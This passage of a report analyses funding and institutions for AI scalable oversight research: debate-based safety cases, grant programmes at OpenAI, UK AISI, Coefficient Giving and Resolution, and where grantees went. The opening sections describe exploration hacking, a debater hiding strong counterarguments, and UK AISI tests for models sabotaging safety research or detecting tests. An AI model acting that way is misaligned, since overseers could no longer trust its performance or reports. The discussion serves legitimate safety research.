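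The second claim is harder, because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process, far too large to run, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line of argument. A theorist would need to prove that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this process, and the company would need to show that the process would usually be right. The later proof for prover-estimator debate supplies much of what the theorist needs when arguments are stable. Whether the process would usually be right depends on human judges. Their random mistakes should average out during training, but mistakes that most judges share would not.

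Buhl and colleagues consider the first claim a major gap because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that training would reward. A debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. Training would then appear finished even though the model could debate better. One possible check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect a full solution to need new white-box techniques, so a grantee could invent one on an open-weight model, but only the company could apply it to its own agent.

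Google DeepMind's experiment has since provided some evidence on this first claim, though Kenton and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. They matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other and found that win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, a sign that training may have levelled off. But when they separately trained the critic on correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, so it had abilities the debate game had not brought out. The players may therefore have settled into a pattern well short of their best play, and a company would need to show more than stable win rates to establish the claim.

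Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly written arguments for systems that already exist. To follow the engineers' practice, a company would have to start its debate safety case before training, while it could still change the protocol or decide not to build the agent.

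Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems above certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. A company could use an argument based on debate in these documents, but the commitments don't require it, and no company appears to have published a safety case based on debate.

In the meantime, UK AISI tests for sabotage directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models, one before its release, to see whether they sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. This gives a company evidence about the same danger without any debate theory. But it can't rule out sabotage by a model that detects the test, which is the case where a theoretical guarantee would be most valuable.

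### Where grantees and fellows went

Two researchers funded by Open Philanthropy later joined AI companies and continued to work on oversight. Collin Burns received a fellowship in 2021, when he was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, and by the end of 2023 he was the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper. Samuel Bowman, who received a grant for work on human feedback, is now at Anthropic.

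Other researchers continued their work outside the companies. Adam Gleave, who had an Open Philanthropy fellowship during his doctorate, writes in his Foresight Institute profile that he co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit that develops new directions in alignment research. Cassidy Laidlaw, a 2022 fellow, was already studying how to align AI systems with human values when Open Philanthropy chose him. In 2025 he and two colleagues published a new definition of reward hacking, which Kenton and colleagues cite. Surya Ganguli, a grantee of both Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Project, is still at Stanford.

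None of these five left the field, but they are weak evidence of how many grantees do, because researchers who change subjects stop appearing in the papers and profiles that make people like Burns easy to follow. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the 50 recipients of OpenAI's Fast Grants, and most Alignment Project grantees are still working on their projects.

Independent research can suffer when a researcher joins a company. Resolution's founders say a shortage of experienced people to start new teams is one thing preventing funders from spending their money. A professor who leaves for a company also stops supervising students, and a company employee may not be free to publish everything. For a funder that wanted to build a lasting alternative to company teams, losing its best grantees to those teams would be a serious setback.

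The same move can also put research to use. At OpenAI, Burns could run weak-to-strong experiments with GPT-4, which he could not have retrained as a student. Academics soon took up the published method, so outside researchers gained from his move too. Two mentors in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, Gabriel Wu and Dylan Sam, also joined OpenAI after studying at Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, and they now advise trainees outside the company.

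Whether a researcher's move to a company helps depends mostly on what they do there. A researcher who keeps working on oversight and can publish may achieve more inside the company than outside it. If they switch to product work, oversight research loses their training, and the grant has paid for part of the company's recruitment. The benefit can also disappear if the company later closes the team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment.

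When a company hires a grantee or uses a grantee's method, the grant may not be the cause. Open Philanthropy chose students who were already promising, and OpenAI might well have hired Burns without the fellowship. Funders could learn more by tracking the people they turned down. UK AISI is well placed to do this because it could compare the teams it funded with the shortlisted teams it rejected.

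## Whether grants last and who sets their direction

Oversight research has not had a permanent home inside or outside the companies. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan, and neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has repeated the grant programme it ran. Coefficient Giving's budget has grown, but it has too few staff to spend the money as fast as it would like. The knowledge and tastes of the people who choose the grants have had more visible influence on the research agenda than company donors have.

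### What became of the Fast Grants

The $10 million in Fast Grants probably includes funds OpenAI had already set aside for outsiders. In a December 2023 talk previewing the paper he wrote with colleagues, Collin Burns mentioned more than $2 million in planned prizes. OpenAI then cancelled the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants.

At least some of the grants outlasted the team. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) came out two months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, and one of its authors acknowledged a Superalignment grant. Its subject is fairly far from the directions OpenAI had listed, so this grantee evidently had some freedom. WashU also reported that Chien-Ju Ho had received his $133,000. Closing the team did not oblige OpenAI to stop paying people outside the company, but it does not seem to have published whether it paid all 50 awards in full.

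The promised contact with OpenAI's researchers was less secure than the money. A one-year fellowship awarded in spring 2024 would have run into 2025, but by August 2024 Sutskever, Leike and Burns had all left, and Fortune (2024) named seven other safety researchers who had gone, including Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman. A student extending OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments could have lost touch with both of the team's leaders and the paper's first author within about half a year. OpenAI may have found other staff to run the Slack workspace and office hours, but there seems to be no public account of either.

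OpenAI had hoped to continue the fellowships if the first year went well, but it does not seem to have offered them again. Each one funded a student for about a quarter of a typical doctorate. OpenAI has since supported outside researchers through its gift to the Alignment Project and then through the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot lasting less than five months. It has given fairly steadily, but a researcher can't plan several years of work around programmes that change each time.

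### The Alignment Project's missing second round

UK AISI intended to run its programme more than once. Its application guidance labelled the 2025 dates "Round 1", and in February 2026 both UK AISI and the UK government announced a second round for that summer. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave the same timetable in March. By August, UK AISI had changed its website to say, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

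The fund may have run out of money, since the first round seems to have used up the full £27 million. A second round would then have needed new donations.

The people who ran the programme were also leaving. In May, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would return to California for family reasons and start a nonprofit. In June, Resolution listed two more members of UK AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among its founders, and expected others to follow. This team had run the Alignment Project. Research sponsors had four weeks to help improve 101 shortlisted proposals, and the 60 funded projects then needed regular calls and milestone checks. A smaller team would have struggled to supervise those projects while choosing new ones. UK AISI has not confirmed either explanation, and both may be true. If the departures were the main cause, then starting a large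 new organisation in the field contributed to the loss of a grant round.

UK AISI was still hiring for alignment work in October 2026, when its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed a post in the alignment team leading work on the risks from AI agents. But for people who study oversight, its other grants are a poor replacement for Alignment Project funding. The Challenge Fund, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, offers up to £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum, and is mainly for security problems such as cyberattacks and AI misuse. UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, chose 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related risks and then closed to applications.

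The gap matters most to grantees with short projects. For instance, a six-month project that started in February 2026 would have ended in August, when there was no new round to apply to.

### Why Coefficient Giving has money it can't spend

Coefficient Giving is short of people who can choose grants. When Jake Mendel wrote *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* in late 2025, its technical safety team had three grant investigators and expected to give out over $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. The final total covered more than 200 grants, which is more than one a week per investigator. The team had tripled in size over the year, and the value of its grants had roughly tripled too. Mendel thought the grants were about as cost-effective as before. If he is right, a lack of staff was limiting how much useful research the team could fund.

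Investigators also improve the proposals. Mendel describes how Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for computing in one experiment. A busier grantmaker might simply have approved the request, but Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that works on formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Such verification could help people check code written by AI.

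Mendel was the only candidate left when Coefficient Giving offered him his job. It looks for grantmakers who could succeed as researchers, but most such people would rather do research. Candidates also need to know the field and many of the people in it, and some excellent researchers lack other skills that grantmaking requires. Coefficient Giving was willing to lower its standards slightly but feared that lowering them a lot would do harm in the long run.

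The shortage continued in 2026. In May, Coefficient Giving extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied. It expected a new grantmaker to give out more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It warned that if it hired one fewer person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. It had also closed one of its calls for proposals to give staff more time to find gaps in the field, recruit founders to fill them and help those founders start.

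This change favours people grantmakers know or can find. A professor with an unusual idea about debate can answer a public call, but a funder looking for someone to lead a new organisation may never contact them.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that a lack of staff was a good reason to leave money unspent. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then give out millions of dollars. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

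Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, replied that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may be trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its extra spending may be worthwhile but less valuable than other grants. Coefficient Giving may also have funded it recently and not have time to investigate it again, or the organisation may still be in its queue. Muehlhauser added that his new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps and founders, which takes far longer than judging applications.

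His reply explains convincingly why Coefficient Giving needs more grantmakers, but less convincingly why the money has to wait. If Coefficient Giving already thinks well of an organisation and only lacks time to reassess it, it could make a modest further grant after a shorter investigation. But this dispute matters less for scalable oversight than you might expect from the sums involved, because METR, Apollo and Palisade mostly study what AI systems can do and how they behave, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism. Another $50 million for these five might do a lot of good without producing a better way to supervise models.

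#### Larger grants for new organisations

In July 2026 Resolution announced that Coefficient Giving would grant it up to $160 million for alignment theory. That maximum is slightly more than all of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 combined and over four times the Alignment Project's fund. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving made the decision only six weeks after the first conversation.

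Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. If it employed 60 people at an assumed $600,000 each per year, including computing, the base grant would last three years. That is longer than a typical Alignment Project grant and more than three times as long as Superalignment existed. Resolution could therefore keep a team together to work on problems that take years, which grants to individual professors rarely allow. But Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so the team depends on one organisation's priorities, as Superalignment depended on OpenAI's. Resolution hopes to find other funders once it has results.

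Coefficient Giving has also committed $11 million to a new nonprofit that works specifically on scalable oversight, with $7 million for the first year and the rest pledged. Its founders left Google DeepMind to pursue their research at a larger scale than they could there. They plan to combine people and AI systems into better judges. The grant drew researchers away from a company team, whereas people usually discuss grants as a way to make up for such departures.

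Large grants to experienced founders do less for students. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for such people. They also expect to compete with other new organisations for the same experienced researchers. OpenAI designed the Fast Grants partly for graduate students and people new to the field. Resolution has a small budget for grants to others, which could replace some of that support, but it says it will also use the budget for shared infrastructure for the field.

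### How company money affects the agenda

OpenAI promised that its $7.5 million gift would not influence how the Alignment Project chose its grantees. This is believable for the first round. Researchers had to apply by September 2025 and OpenAI announced its gift the following February, so few applicants are likely to have written their proposals to please OpenAI. UK AISI also had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals.

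However, this promise came from one donor, and the fund's rules still let each funder apply its own criteria. Anthropic belonged to the coalition from the start, so it could have applied its own criteria in the first round, and OpenAI could do so in a later one. There is no public sign that either company has used this power to steer the awards. OpenAI could also influence the fund indirectly, because the fund received a fifth of its money from OpenAI and has a reason to keep it interested.

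Companies' ideas can also reach applicants without company funding. In its list of priority areas, UK AISI suggested looking at research agendas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This is sensible because company researchers know which problems arise in practice. But OpenAI wanted the fund to support ideas that differ from the companies' own, and applicants who follow company agendas are less likely to produce them. UK AISI partly avoided this by welcoming proposals on problems that nobody had listed.

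A company has much more control when it runs the programme itself. OpenAI chose the priority areas for its Safety Fellowship and is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work, which puts someone who wants to prove theorems about debate at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines, an AI company that had recently released two open-weight models, offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its own service, Tinker. The first group of topics suggested in its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) is about making models safer to release openly. It also invited other ideas, but the credits are for safety research on open-weight models. A student could use them to train debaters but not to pay human judges.

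The AI Safety Fund began with more distance between donors and grantees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders created it in late 2023 with over $10 million, and the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over after the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

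Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 projects that together received more than $5 million. Only one has oversight in its title, and many of the others are about biological or cyber risks. The fund chose these themes in late 2024, before its manager changed, so the change doesn't explain them. The Forum now plans to use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems, which leaves little room for theoretical work that might take years to become useful. Grantees also have less protection than before, since the companies whose models they might criticise now manage the fund through their own association.

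Even independent funders may soon rely more on wealth from AI companies. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and donors who gain from Anthropic's stock market listing could bring an enormous amount of new money. These donors could give researchers complete freedom and still have a stake in the results. For instance, if they funded a proof that a company's main oversight method will eventually fail, their shares in that company might lose value.

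### Whether funders neglect the hardest problems

Funders with no ties to companies can also choose the wrong research. A critic who commented on Mendel's post had spoken to Coefficient Giving three times and concluded that it could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly did not. The critic thought that most of its grantmakers, with Mendel a partial exception, understood experiments on current models much better than those problems and so could not tell which proposals would help.

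According to the critic, ordinary conversations rarely correct this. Most people who talk to a funder want money for a particular project, so the funder has good reason to discount what they say about the field. People who understand the hard problems are also often bad at explaining the case for experiments in terms experimenters would accept, so they are less persuasive. The critic guessed that one grantmaker with the right knowledge could double the amount of really well-directed money.

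Some comments from Coefficient Giving's staff support this diagnosis. Mendel called its technical strategy underdeveloped, and said that when it neglects an area, it often does so because it lacks time or the expertise to recognise good proposals. A colleague commented that without Mendel, Coefficient Giving would have made fewer and less useful grants for theory and interpretability, because the colleague knew those subjects less well. But this also partly answers the critic, since Coefficient Giving had hired someone with the missing knowledge and he had funded dozens of projects.

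Experiments on current models also appeal to funders because they are easier to judge. A grantmaker can see within months whether a weak-to-strong method has raised PGR, while a new definition in debate theory may take years to prove useful. Irving describes a similar bias inside companies in *Reflections on AISI*. He writes that company researchers easily come to think the work companies do best is the most important, and he partly blames groupthink.

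The grant to Resolution is the best evidence that Coefficient Giving's priorities have changed, since it came less than a year after the criticism and is largely for theory. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, described the organisation's plans in *Import AI 461* as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. At least one senior person at an AI company therefore seems to agree that this kind of research has been short of money.

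Resolution hopes to prove that methods such as debate are safe under certain assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks in general, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. A critic who thinks the hardest problem is whether the assumptions will hold for a superintelligent system could support this research and still see a gap in what Coefficient Giving funds.

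A few people will also make many of the spending decisions. Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors a lot of freedom, but they will all report to Irving. The critic suggested involving more people by letting researchers distribute part of Coefficient Giving's money while continuing their own work. Many of the researchers the critic had recommended to Coefficient Giving were willing to do this, though they did not want to give up research to become full-time grantmakers. This would bring in people who know the neglected problems and ease the shortage of grantmakers.
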